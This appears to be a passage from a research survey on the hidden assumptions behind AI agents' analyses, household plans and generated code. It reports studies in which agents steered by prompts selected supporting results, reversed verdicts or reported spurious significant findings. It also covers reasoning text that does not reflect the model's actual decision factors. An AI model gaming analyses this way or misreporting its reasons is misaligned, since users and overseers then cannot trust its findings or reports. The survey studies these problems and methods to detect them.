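
Gao and Xiao's results for trading volume look much like this example. The table shows the choice that explained most of the variance in each quantity.

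| Quantity | Most important choice | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Price impact of trades | Which measure to use | 62% |
| Volatility | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realized spread (a measure of dealers' earnings) | Whether larger trades count for more | 14% |

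Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume also depends on the share price. As with "top customers", the right measure depends on what the user meant by "volume".

A choice can matter even when it explains a low share of the variance. For volatility, the middle half of all estimates spanned 0.54 percentage points a year. Among agents that made the same choice about logarithms, the middle half spanned at most 0.12 points. A few extreme estimates probably inflated the variance and made this choice look minor.

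After the agents reviewed one another's work in writing, 42% changed their measure, but the spread of their results stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. Of the agents measuring volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those measuring it in shares switched to dollars. Agents can apparently converge by copying, so agreement among agents that have seen each other's answers is poor evidence that the answer is right.

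### What repeated runs miss

Repeated runs reveal a choice only if the agents make it differently. Suppose a share s of runs takes one option and the rest take another. The chance that n independent runs all agree, and so hide the choice, is

sⁿ + (1 − s)ⁿ

Of the 150 Claude Code agents, 60 counted shares. Five runs from a similar group would all agree at most 0.4⁵ + 0.6⁵ ≈ 9% of the time, so they would very likely show the user that there was a choice. But when Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares. At that rate, ten runs would all agree about 75% of the time, and the user would probably not learn that dollars were an option.

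Some choices stayed hidden no matter how many agents ran, because every agent made the same one. All 150 Claude Code agents fitted a trend line to the data, and none calculated relative changes, although 58% of the human teams had. Gao and Xiao note that their wording may have encouraged this.

Running more than one model helps reveal choices that agents could make differently. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 chose another. Someone who ran only Opus would have seen no disagreement about which family to use.

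### Whether a stated belief steers an agent

Bertran and colleagues conclude that personas can steer an agent's results, but the main experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues seems to contradict this. Claude Code and Codex each did 20 runs testing the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. In a second set of runs, the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believes the hypothesis and favours tougher immigration laws. In a third, the prompt included an instruction to select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The table shows how many of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis.

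| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Told to select supporting results | 18 | 5 |

The stated belief hardly moved the average estimate, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The belief did seem to change the agents' methods. For example, Claude Code included more countries, and Codex built more elaborate models. But none of these shifts was large enough on its own to rule out chance.

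Telling Claude Code to select supporting results also changed its estimates little, but it reversed the written verdict in most runs. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing decision rules, noting that 12 of the 20 plans didn't specify what would count as support. Missing rules can't be the main cause, because even if all 12 of those runs supported the hypothesis, at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so too.

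Most of the conflict with the February study disappears once we separate giving an agent a belief from giving it an order. The gaps of 34 to 66 points are between a sceptic and an agent ordered to search for evidence. Bertran and colleagues also found a modest difference between the sceptical and convinced personas, which state only a belief.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports a third experiment, which is harder to reconcile with the others. The researchers gave Claude Code agents the same immigration surveys, either a pro- or an anti-immigration belief, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups' reported effects differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human researchers with opposing views. The same pattern appeared in questions about coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

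Alizadeh and colleagues averaged across every model an agent fitted, whereas Miao and colleagues looked at the one model each agent chose to report after fitting 100, in ten rounds of ten. In Miao and colleagues' logs, the gap between the two beliefs was close to zero in the first round, grew over the next nine, and widened again when the agents picked a final model. Selection therefore explains only part of the difference, because the averages had already separated before the agents selected anything.

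The ten rounds are probably more important. In each round, the agent saw its earlier results before deciding what to try next. Two agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical negative estimates from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent treated them as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and added controls. The agents in the other study wrote a plan before they started, which left them less room to change their analysis in response to results.

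Two other differences would have made an effect harder for Alizadeh and colleagues to find. They compared an anti-immigration prompt with a neutral one rather than a pro-immigration one. They also had only 20 runs per group, too few to tell whether a rise from two verdicts to five was chance or a real effect. The models differed as well, though Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

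A user is unlikely to spot such steering in the finished report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports by Miao and colleagues' agents, and pass rates for opposing beliefs didn't differ significantly. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and 78% passed by majority vote, although the experts often disagreed with one another.

### Choices missing from the list

Because repeated runs mostly rediscover the same choices, Gao and Xiao also tried listing the choices once. One agent lists the choices behind a published result, a second rejects the indefensible options, a third runs combinations of the rest, and a fourth checks the code. They ran 1,755 combinations across ten published studies. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the published definition of the outcome, but in 2% of those that used an alternative definition. The published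 articles didn't mention most of the choices that could overturn a conclusion, so human researchers make unstated assumptions too.

No such list can cover an option that nobody thought of. The February study sorted its agents' decisions into 21 categories fixed in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined 207 of that study's soccer analyses. Of 1,120 recorded decisions, 33% fitted none of the categories.

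ForkSCOPE builds the list from the analyses. A language model first identifies the lines of each agent's code that embody a decision and links those decisions to sentences in the report. It then merges different descriptions of the same action. Finally, it groups actions as alternatives if one competent analyst couldn't do both in the same script. An analyst can adjust for both a player's age and his position, so those are separate decisions. But the main analysis either includes players with no skin-tone rating or excludes them, so those are alternatives.

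ForkSCOPE found 317 such sets in 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones. Most were rare, but 17 came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and split them substantially. The February study's main codebook had no counterpart for 60% of the most common decisions. A user would be unlikely to think of specifying how to handle missing skin-tone ratings, but that decision helped predict an agent's verdict.

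Linking code to reports also directly exposes unstated assumptions. The reports left out 7% to 9% of the decisions in the code, though this figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues had a different model do the reading. The number of sets also varied from about 281 to 317 when they repeated the grouping on identical input, mostly because of rare decisions. When they rebuilt everything from scratch, all 40 sets that more than ten analyses had reached came out the same.

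### Adjusting a p-value for the agent's choices

Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value" to measure how unusual a reported result is among many analyses. It is twice the share of acceptable analyses with a result at least as extreme in the same direction. One human team had found a very strong negative effect of immigration, with an m-value of 0.03. The m-value depends on which analyses are included. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *Inference After Coding Agents* that adding runs with a more extreme persona would make extreme results look ordinary.

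Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value instead. An ordinary p-value assumes that the analyst chose the test before seeing the data. An agent that tries several tests and reports the most impressive one will often find a small p-value by chance. The researchers simulated data with no real effects and asked four leading agents for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a test chosen in advance.

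The correction multiplies the p-value by a factor λ:

λ = chance of choosing this analysis when its p-value is this small or smaller ÷ chance of choosing it overall

In a simple example, an agent reports a particular analysis with probability 1 − p, so it is more likely to report a smaller p-value. If there is no real effect, it reports this analysis half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when p is 0.05 or less. λ is therefore 0.975 ÷ 0.5 = 1.95. A reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.05 × 1.95 = 0.0975, which is no longer significant.

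With a real agent, nobody knows these chances, so Gunsilius and colleagues estimate them by replaying the agent. They draw many small random samples of the data, typically a tenth of the original size, and run the agent's finished code on each. This takes little computing and separates the samples where the analysis looks at least as impressive as before from the rest. They then start the agent afresh on samples from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis. In their simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%.

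Researchers can also use the replays to check what an agent reports about itself. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. On minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis, so its p-value needed no correction.

That second result shows that the method corrects for choices that depend on the results, but not for an assumption that the agent makes every time. An agent that always measures trading volume in dollars, for example, has a λ of 1 even if its user wanted the number of shares. The method also requires a prompt that the user fixed before seeing the data, an agent that describes its analysis accurately, and a request narrow enough for the agent to choose the same analysis repeatedly.

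Gunsilius and colleagues add that the latest models seem to resist steering by personas. A stated belief may therefore matter less than it did a year ago, but simply asking for a compelling finding still produced many false findings.

### What rerunning costs

The published costs range from tens of dollars to more than a thousand.

| Study | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 60 runs, about 6,000 fitted models | About $100 |
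| Gao and Xiao, repeated runs | 150 agents, three stages each | $1,558 and 25 hours |
| Gao and Xiao, listing choices once | Eight agent sessions per published study | $28 to $96 and two to five hours |
| Balaji and colleagues | Sorting the choices in 223 existing analyses | $804 |

Interpreting the runs can cost more than producing them. Balaji and colleagues spent about $3.60 per analysis on sorting the choices, while a run in Miao and colleagues' study cost $1.68. The statistical correction also requires many replays. Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 for each analysis in one experiment, which would cost about $400 at $1.68 each.

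These sums are small compared with the cost of a wrong decision about a medicine or a government policy, but too large for most everyday questions. For everyday questions, five or ten runs are enough to reveal a choice if the agent picks each option fairly often. The runs have to be isolated from one another, because agents in Gao and Xiao's early trials found and copied each other's output.

Rerunning also requires work that an agent can repeat without consequences. The sales manager can have the agent compile the list of customers ten times without sending the offer. Customers who appear on only some of the lists would help her find the choices her request left open. But if every run starts the sales records in January of this year, Lindqvist will be missing from all ten lists, and she won't learn why by comparing them.

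## Household agents that plan over their own assumptions

Many models write out their thinking before they act and mention some of their guesses, so an agent's reasoning text may reveal assumptions that comparing runs can't. Seo, Lim and colleagues (*From Assumptions to Actions*, 2026) built a household agent that collects these guesses and plans with them. They released the system in February 2026 and named it PCE after its Planner, Composer and Evaluator.

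The agent and a partner share a simulated house and a joint goal, such as putting a pudding, a juice, an apple and two cupcakes on the coffee table. Each sees only the room it is in and can't see inside closed cupboards. They can message each other, but sending a message takes time that the agent could have spent moving.

Seo and colleagues use "assumption" for any unverified belief about the house, such as where the cupcakes are or whether the partner already has them. This is broader than the sense used so far, because the agent can find the cupcakes by looking, whereas only the sales manager can say what "top" means. I'll call these beliefs about the house guesses.

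### From reasoning text to a tree

The Planner is a language model that receives the goal, the progress so far, recent messages and actions, and a list of possible next actions with distances. It picks an action and writes its reasons. Seo and colleagues noticed that the reasons for each action usually depend on a single guess, such as that the bathroom cabinet might contain something useful. The model rarely compares these guesses.

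The Composer, a second call to the language model, arranges the guesses as a decision tree. It starts with the guess that is most uncertain and matters most to the choice of action, and creates one branch for true and one for false. It repeats this on each branch, up to a depth of three, and stops early if another guess wouldn't change the action. Each path ends in one action, which can be a message to the partner. If the Planner's text doesn't supply enough guesses, the Composer adds its own.

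In an example from the system's prompt, the agent is in the bathroom and needs three forks for the dishwasher. The first guess is that the bathroom cabinet, 3.35 metres away, contains a fork. If so, the agent should check there. If not, the next guess is that its partner, Bob, has already taken the fork, in which case the agent should ask him. The remaining branches lead to the kitchen (7.38 metres away), the bedroom (8.39 metres) and the living room (13.89 metres).

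### Scoring the paths

The Evaluator, a third call to the model, scores every path:

U(S, a) = L(S) × G(a) − λC(a)

S is the scenario, which is the combination of guesses along the path, and a is the action at the end of that path. L(S) is the likelihood of the scenario, G(a) is how much the action would advance the goal if the scenario is true, and C(a) is the action's cost. The cost is α times the distance for a move, or β times the length of the text for a message. Seo and colleagues set α, β and λ to 1. The agent takes the action on the path with the highest score.

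Suppose the agent has found the bathroom cabinet empty and has three paths left. The scores in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Action | L | G | C | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob hasn't taken the forks, and they are in the kitchen | Search the kitchen | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Bob hasn't taken the forks, and they are in the bedroom | Search the bedroom | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
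| Bob has taken the forks | Ask Bob | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The kitchen scores 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.19, so the agent goes there. If it had just seen Bob at the dishwasher, it might raise the likelihood that he has the forks to 0.6 and lower the kitchen's to 0.3. Asking would then score 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.37 and the kitchen 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.35 = −0.08, so the agent would ask.

The rule probably undervalues questions, because it counts an action's gain as zero whenever the scenario on its path is false. Asking Bob is useful even if he doesn't have the forks, since he can say which rooms he has searched. If his answer were worth 0.4 in the other two scenarios, asking would score 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.41. The same correction would raise the kitchen's score less, because not finding the forks there rules out only one room.

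The Evaluator's scores are also rough. Four experts scored the same paths on a scale from 1 to 5, and the Evaluator differed from them by an average of 0.91 points on likelihood, 1.10 on gain and 0.88 on cost. Seo and colleagues call this strong alignment, but an evaluator that always answered 3 would be off by only 1.2 points if the experts used all five scores equally often.

### Fewer steps and fewer messages

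Seo and colleagues used two benchmarks to compare PCE with four earlier systems whose agents rely heavily on messages: CoELA, REVECA, CaPo and CoTS. C-WAH measures how many steps two agents take to put three to five objects in the right place. TDW-MAT measures what share of ten objects the agents deliver to a destination in the time allowed.

| Model | C-WAH steps, PCE | C-WAH steps, earlier systems | TDW-MAT deliveries, PCE | TDW-MAT deliveries, earlier systems |
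|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.8 | 46.8 to 64.0 | 87.5% | 62.5% to 81.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49.6 | 53.9 to 72.7 | 81.3% | 55.0% to 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 62.6 to 77.2 | 70.8% | 45.8% to 67.5% |

PCE did best in every comparison. With GPT-4o mini, it sent 1.7 messages per C-WAH task, compared with 6.0 to 10.2 for the other systems. But it didn't always save computation. On TDW-MAT with the same model, it processed 75% more text than CoELA.

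The researchers then removed parts of PCE and reran C-WAH with GPT-4o mini.

| Version | Steps | Messages | Tokens (pieces of text processed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PCE | 42.8 | 1.7 | 44,000 |
| Without the Planner | 56.5 | 9.5 | 140,000 |
| Without the Composer | 46.8 | 0.3 | 33,000 |
| Without the Evaluator | 47.3 | 1.2 | 45,000 |
| Planner alone | 46.7 | 2.4 | 27,000 |

The Planner alone matched REVECA, the best of the earlier systems, and needed about 14 fewer steps than the next best of them. Building and scoring the tree saved only four more steps and used 66% more tokens. Without the Planner's text, the tree worsened performance overall.

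Even that four-step difference is uncertain. C-WAH has only ten tasks in this study, and letting the agent remember two or four recent messages instead of three raised the average to about 49.6 steps. That increase is larger than the one from removing the tree, so either the settings closely fit these ten tasks or the results vary a lot between runs.

Retests by other groups have had mixed results. In *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered both benchmarks so that some objects needed two agents to carry them. With GPT-4o mini, PCE was still faster on average than CoELA, REVECA and CoTS.

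Newer models don't seem to need the tree. *Grounded in Imagination* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared PCE with an agent that simply picks its next action. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PCE took 41.7 steps on C-WAH and the simple agent 39.8. On 240 new household tasks, PCE succeeded in 82.5% and the simple agent in 84.6%. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 83.3% and 87.1%. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival system and wrote their own adaptation of PCE, but that adaptation also failed to help on C-WAH, one of the two benchmarks where PCE had originally done well.

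Seo and colleagues also had twelve people work with the agent in C-WAH. Each person tried three versions: PCE, a silent version that never sent messages, and a talkative version that sent one before every physical action. Tasks took 72.4 steps with PCE, 75.7 with the silent version and 114.3 with the talkative one. People rated PCE significantly higher than the silent version on trust and on acting as they intended, and significantly higher than the talkative version on usefulness and efficiency. One participant complained that with the talkative version, "my workflow was constantly interrupted". The two alternatives were extremes, so the study doesn't show that PCE chooses its messages better than another moderately talkative agent would.

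### A running record of facts and guesses

PCE builds a new tree for each decision. Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, instead had a robot keep a record throughout the task. Their system, CLUE, was released in September 2026 and runs on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After each observation, a language model rewrites a record with these fields:

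- the goal
- confirmed objects and places
- guesses that the robot has yet to verify, and those it has ruled out
- open questions that still matter to the task

In one task, the robot has to "locate the barrel with the hazardous content" without knowing where the barrels are or what counts as a hazard. It uses its map to identify three candidates. The first turns out not to be a barrel, so the robot adds it to the ruled-out guesses. Tarps cover the other two, so their contents remain an open question. The robot pulls off the tarps, reads the signs underneath and finds that the third candidate contains dangerous chemicals.

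CLUE attempted 15 tasks once each, in two indoor settings and one outdoor setting, and completed 13. A version given step-by-step instructions completed 14. A third planner, which made one plan from the map and relied on whatever the map returned, completed three. CLUE took 223 seconds on average, compared with 175 for the version given instructions, mainly because it had to inspect false leads.

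This comparison shows the value of checking a guess and replanning, but it doesn't isolate the value of the written record. Li and colleagues come closer to isolating this in tests of their own system, BeliefAct, which writes down questions with several possible answers, gives each answer a probability, and marks it as open, supported or refuted. It also records what the robot should see if an answer is true. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, BeliefAct completed 86.7% of the 240 tasks in an average of 61.4 rounds, compared with 84.2% in 65.5 rounds when it had to rebuild its list of questions every round. Keeping the list helped more on tasks where someone else moved objects while the robot was away. On those tasks, rebuilding it raised the average from 44.1 to 50.4 rounds. With GPT-6.1 Terra, however, BeliefAct did about as well as the simple agent, completing 87.9% of tasks against 87.1%.

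CLUE also had to interpret what people wanted, which PCE's tests didn't require because their goals named every object and its destination. When told "I need something to carry my robot outside", CLUE suggested a packing box instead of a cart. This is the kind of assumption that matters to the sales manager, and CLUE couldn't have settled it by inspecting more. CLUE can move, inspect, grasp, place, search its map and give a final answer, but it can't ask the user a question.

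Writing down a guess about what the user wants can still help. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) reports that agents performed worse when they had to infer a household's preferences from a few demonstrations, but recovered much of the loss by stating the inferred preference before acting.

### Guesses that never reach the tree

The main doubt about PCE is that the model may rely on assumptions it never wrote down. The Composer partly addresses this by adding assumptions missing from the Planner's text. In one case, the Planner proposed walking to a distant kitchen because kitchens contain food. The Composer added the possibility that Bob had already emptied the kitchen, and the agent delivered the item it was holding instead.

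Experts judged 80.6% of the guesses in PCE's trees valid, and 76.7% when the Planner's text was vague. They judged only guesses the Composer had written, so these figures don't measure how many important ones it left out. The closest evidence on omissions comes from BeliefAct, where the robot can't give any weight to an answer missing from its list of guesses. Before the robot had seen any relevant evidence, the list included the true answer at least 92% of the time in three kinds of task and 80% in a fourth. This fell to 48% when the robot had to guess how a visitor was moving objects, and 26% when it had to guess which foods an unseen helper would deliver.

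The written reasons may also differ from the ones that drive the decision. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with wrong reasoning but kept its input images the same. Its F1 score for navigation fell from 72% to 12%, so text written before an action can strongly influence that action. But capable models did better when they chose the action first and explained it afterwards, which means they can make good decisions without first writing out their reasons. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged doing so less than 20% of the time.

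PCE limits this problem by taking its action from the tree, so the written guesses affect what it does. The Evaluator's scores can still depend on unwritten guesses. If the model rates a trip to the kitchen as very useful because it assumes Bob is busy elsewhere, that assumption may appear only as a high score.

Seo and colleagues built the tree for the agent to plan with, not for people to review. It can hold seven guesses and eight paths for a single decision, and most of the guesses are about facts the agent will soon check itself. CLUE's record would be easier to adapt for users. For the sales manager, it might list the fifty-name limit as confirmed, "top means revenue" as a guess, and Okoro's two addresses as an open question. She could correct the guess in a few seconds if the agent wrote it down and showed it to her before sending the emails.

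## Extracting assumptions from generated code: AssumptionMiner

Code contains assumptions that the model's reasoning may never mention. For example, a program that stores passwords has to store them in some particular way, even if the model chose that way without saying so. AssumptionMiner, which Wu released in July 2026, reads a program that a model has just written, lists the choices that the request left open, and lets the developer change them one at a time.

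Wu's main example is the login system described earlier, which the developer requests in one sentence. A typical model answers with fewer than a dozen lines of code, which settle five details that the developer didn't mention:

- The program hashes passwords with MD5, which attackers can crack quickly.
- Its session tokens are random identifiers with no signature and no expiry date.
- After three failed attempts, it raises a bare exception instead of a structured error.
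- It keeps sessions in memory, so they vanish when the program restarts.
- It searches its records one by one, which gets slower as the number of users grows.

A correct password gets a token and a wrong one doesn't, so ordinary tests would pass. The developer might not find out that the program uses MD5 until someone steals the passwords.

Simpler programs have the same problem. Wu's second example is a seven-line function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. It returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, stops at the first pair, returns an empty list if there is no pair, and uses extra memory to save time, none of which the request specified.

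### From code to a list of choices

A separate call to a language model produces the list of assumptions from the request and the finished code, although Wu describes the code and the list as a single output. The prompt has two stages. In the first, the model reasons about every design decision that the request didn't require and names a realistic alternative to each. In the second, it turns its findings into records with fixed fields.

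The record for the MD5 choice has an identifier, a category (security), a description of the choice, a rationale, a list of alternatives such as bcrypt, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and a severity of low, medium or high. The rationale is meant to explain why the first model chose MD5, but the extractor has only the request and the code, so it can give a plausible reason at best.

The next step links each record to lines of code. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, in which functions contain statements and statements contain smaller expressions. The software takes keywords from the record, such as "password" and "MD5", and searches for them in the parts of the tree relevant to the record's category. For an error policy, these include exception-handling clauses. It then narrows each match to the smallest part of the tree that covers it.

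The developer sees the code beside a column of red, amber and green cards, one for each record. Hovering over a card highlights the lines linked to it. If the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt and presses "Regenerate", a model receives the old choice, the new choice, and the linked lines with five lines of context on either side. It then rewrites only the linked lines.

### Six kinds of choice

To test the extractor, Wu assembled 180 short programming tasks with a reference list of 676 assumptions. For each of the six categories, the table gives the share of tasks with at least one such assumption and the F1 score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. F1 again combines precision, the share of extracted assumptions that match the list, and recall, the share of the list that the extractor finds.

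| Category | What it covers | Share of tasks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | What the program expects of its inputs | 86% | 0.71 |
| Error policy | How it signals that something failed | 81% | 0.77 |
| Performance | Algorithms and data structures | 76% | 0.85 |
| Data format | The form of its output | 75% | 0.80 |
| Persistence | Where and how it stores data | 4% | 0.67 |
| Security | Passwords, encryption and access | 3% | 0.50 |

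The benchmark contains only five security choices because most of its tasks are standard coding exercises, which don't involve logins. These choices matter most, since one weak hashing method can compromise a whole system, and they are among the hardest to recover. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B put seven assumptions in this category, and three matched. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, another open model, put ten there, and four matched. Extractors also invented security features, such as tokens that expire after an hour in a program whose tokens never expire.

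Five cases can't establish how well a model finds security assumptions. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) used a larger sample of 50 real functions with known flaws, in ten programming languages. Their system, CREED, infers what the developer must have believed and looks for conditions that would make the belief false. One of the functions handles logins and returns the same error for an unknown email address as for a wrong password. Its developer presumably believed that an attacker couldn't tell the two apart. But the function hashes the password only if the address exists, which makes it reply more slowly, so an attacker can find out who has an account by timing the replies.

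CREED correctly explained 39 of the 50 flaws and produced 7.9 reports for each flaw it explained, or about six reports per function. Every function in the sample had a flaw. In an ordinary project, where most functions have no flaw, a developer would have to read far more reports to find each real problem.

### Noticing a choice and naming it

Wu scores the extractors in two ways. Under the lenient rule, an extracted assumption counts as a match if the reference list has an assumption in the same category for that task. Under the strict rule, their descriptions must also refer to the same choice.

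| Extractor | Right kind of choice | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| Comments in the code, no model | 0.225 | 0.079 |

The lenient scores are much less impressive than they look. Suppose a program ignored the code and listed one assumption in each of the four common categories for every task. It would make 180 × 4 = 720 predictions. Adding up the shares of tasks in the earlier table, about 572 of them would be right:

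F1 = 2 × 572 ÷ (720 + 676) ≈ 0.82

That equals the best combination of open models, so a score of 0.816 doesn't show that the extractor understood anything about a particular program.

The strict scores are therefore the ones to rely on. The combined extractor listed 689 assumptions, and its F1 of 0.662 implies that about 450 of them matched a choice on the reference list. For the average program, a developer would see about four cards. Two or three would match the list, one would not, and one choice on the list would have no card. The strict rule is still approximate, because it compares descriptions using a numerical similarity measure, which agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs.

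GPT-4o wrote the reference list using the same prompt as the extractors, which probably inflates its own score. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the entries for the 30 tasks that Wu had written specially. They rejected only two of 111, which suggests that most of the listed assumptions are sound, but their check can't show how many GPT-4o missed. If another model finds an assumption that GPT-4o missed, it counts as a mistake. Nobody checked the lists for the other 150 tasks, which come from two public collections that the models had probably seen in training.

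The programs average 11 lines, and the models date from 2024. Today's models would probably score higher on programs this short.

### What the code decided and what a question would have asked

In a pilot on the 30 special tasks, Wu also had a model write the questions it would ask before coding, and scored them against the same reference lists. The questions had an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.59 for the two-stage inspection of the code.

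Questions fall short partly because many choices arise only as the code is written. Whether to use extra memory to save time comes up only once the model has an algorithm that makes this possible, just as the question of refunds arose for the sales manager's agent only after it chose to rank customers by revenue. Some of a model's questions also concern details it then handles sensibly or features it never builds. Even a good question about two-factor authentication doesn't reveal the use of MD5.

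However, the comparison favours inspection because the reference list contains only choices found in the finished code, so a useful question about something the code lacks scores nothing. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. When Wu asked a model to list its assumptions without the two stages, the score was 0.41, barely above the score for questions. Step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.56. Some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.59 may therefore come from the more careful prompt.

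Newer models can anticipate more of the gaps if they generate enough questions. When Fang and colleagues had models brainstorm questions for about four rounds, the questions covered most of the details that had been deleted from the tasks. But even after CONTRA removed questions that wouldn't change the program's behaviour, only 22% of the rest matched a deleted detail. (This figure comes from a different benchmark, so it can't be compared with Wu's.) In the same group's earlier tests, extra reasoning improved the code but hardly helped models notice missing details.

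Reading the code can also reveal assumptions that rerunning the model might not, because the model may make the same choice each time. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) removed requirements from 49 small programming problems and tested whether models met them anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions passed tests of the remaining requirements 94% of the time, but on average 54.5% of those passing solutions broke a removed requirement. The model wrote five solutions to each problem, and in 45 of the 47 problems on which it could be scored, either all the passing solutions broke a removed requirement or none did. For instance, a request for the unique elements of a list no longer said that they should be in ascending order, and every passing solution got the order wrong. Comparing five such programs might not alert the developer, but a card describing the order would.

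Some gaps still require asking the user. An extractor may well overlook a missing feature, such as a way to reset a website password, because no line of code reflects the choice to leave it out. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, tested asking questions on larger jobs, using 341 requests for games, small apps and websites. Asking simulated users before coding improved both the written requirements and the software. But vague users revealed little even in long conversations, and new requirements often emerged late, when users changed their minds.

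### Changing one choice

A card is more useful if it points to the right lines. Wu counts a link as correct if the lines marked by both the software and the reference make up at least half of the lines marked by either. If the reference marks lines 4 and 5 and the software marks lines 4 to 7, they share two of the four lines, which is just enough to pass.

On the 109 assumptions that people had verified, the syntax-tree method got 56.9% of the links right, and a plain keyword search got 60.6%, though the syntax-tree matches were somewhat tighter on average. Having Qwen2.5-Coder-32B find the lines raised the figure to 64.2% but required another model call for each assumption. A developer who relied on the highlighting would look at the wrong lines, or too many of them, more than a third of the time.

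Wu then changed one assumption in each of the 180 programs and compared four ways of updating the code with GPT-4o. The second column gives the edit distance, roughly the share of the text that changed.

| Method | Edit distance | Programs that compile |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the request and start again | 0.57 | 100% |
| Regenerate the whole program with the new choice | 0.55 | 100% |
| Give the model all the code and ask for an edit | 0.31 | 100% |
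| AssumptionMiner, linked lines only | 0.24 | 83% |

AssumptionMiner changed the least code but broke one program in six. Wu attributes most of the failures to cascading edits, in which changing one assumption invalidates the lines linked to another. In the login program, the line that returns "False" for a wrong password is linked to the error policy, but it was written to fit the MD5 check. It no longer fits after the switch to bcrypt, and the model that rewrote the hashing wasn't told to change it.

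For a program of this size, giving the model all the code is the better choice. It changed only slightly more text, and the revised code always compiled. Neither finding shows that the revised program does what the developer wanted, since Wu didn't run functional tests. An edit can also be small because it left out something necessary.

### From eleven lines to a whole repository

Working software consists of many files, and Wu's method would have to clear several hurdles there. The first is the length of the list. If assumptions are as frequent in a 500-line change as in the benchmark, there would be

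500 ÷ 10.7 × 3.8 ≈ 178

of them. At ten seconds each, reading the cards would take half an hour. The two developers who verified Wu's list needed about two minutes per entry, although they were checking more than a user would. A developer could read only the red cards, but Wu's experiments don't test whether the severity ratings are any good.

An extractor would also have to distinguish the model's own choices from ones it copied. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents add a function to a small web application. With no examples to follow, all four preferred the same option for each of six choices, such as returning a task's ID as a number instead of text. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. Showing a developer a card about text IDs would waste their time if their project has always used them.

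*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a possible source of such conventions. Its system uses a project's syntax trees to propose unwritten rules, checks them against the matching code, and keeps links to the evidence. In Jinja, a Python library for web templates, several functions return a special "undefined" value when they receive empty input, but others don't, so the system has to determine where the rule applies.

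Copying can also undo a developer's corrections. If the developer changes a choice in one function but the old pattern remains in neighbouring files, the next agent will probably bring it back. Zhu and colleagues found that a written rule prevents this. In four open-source projects, agents produced working code with the requested pattern in 117 of 120 trials with the rule and 0 of 120 without it. AssumptionMiner would therefore need to save each correction as a standing instruction as well as edit the code.

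Finally, the extractor would need to find assumptions whose effects lie in other files. The closest evidence comes from code review. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol review 339 changes that agents had made across 91 repositories. The reviewer raised 23% of the concerns on a reference list when given the change and the repository, 26% when also given the complete record of the agent's run, and 30% with a map that organised the evidence in that record. The list covers faults of every kind, so these figures don't measure the extraction of assumptions alone, but they are all well below 0.66.

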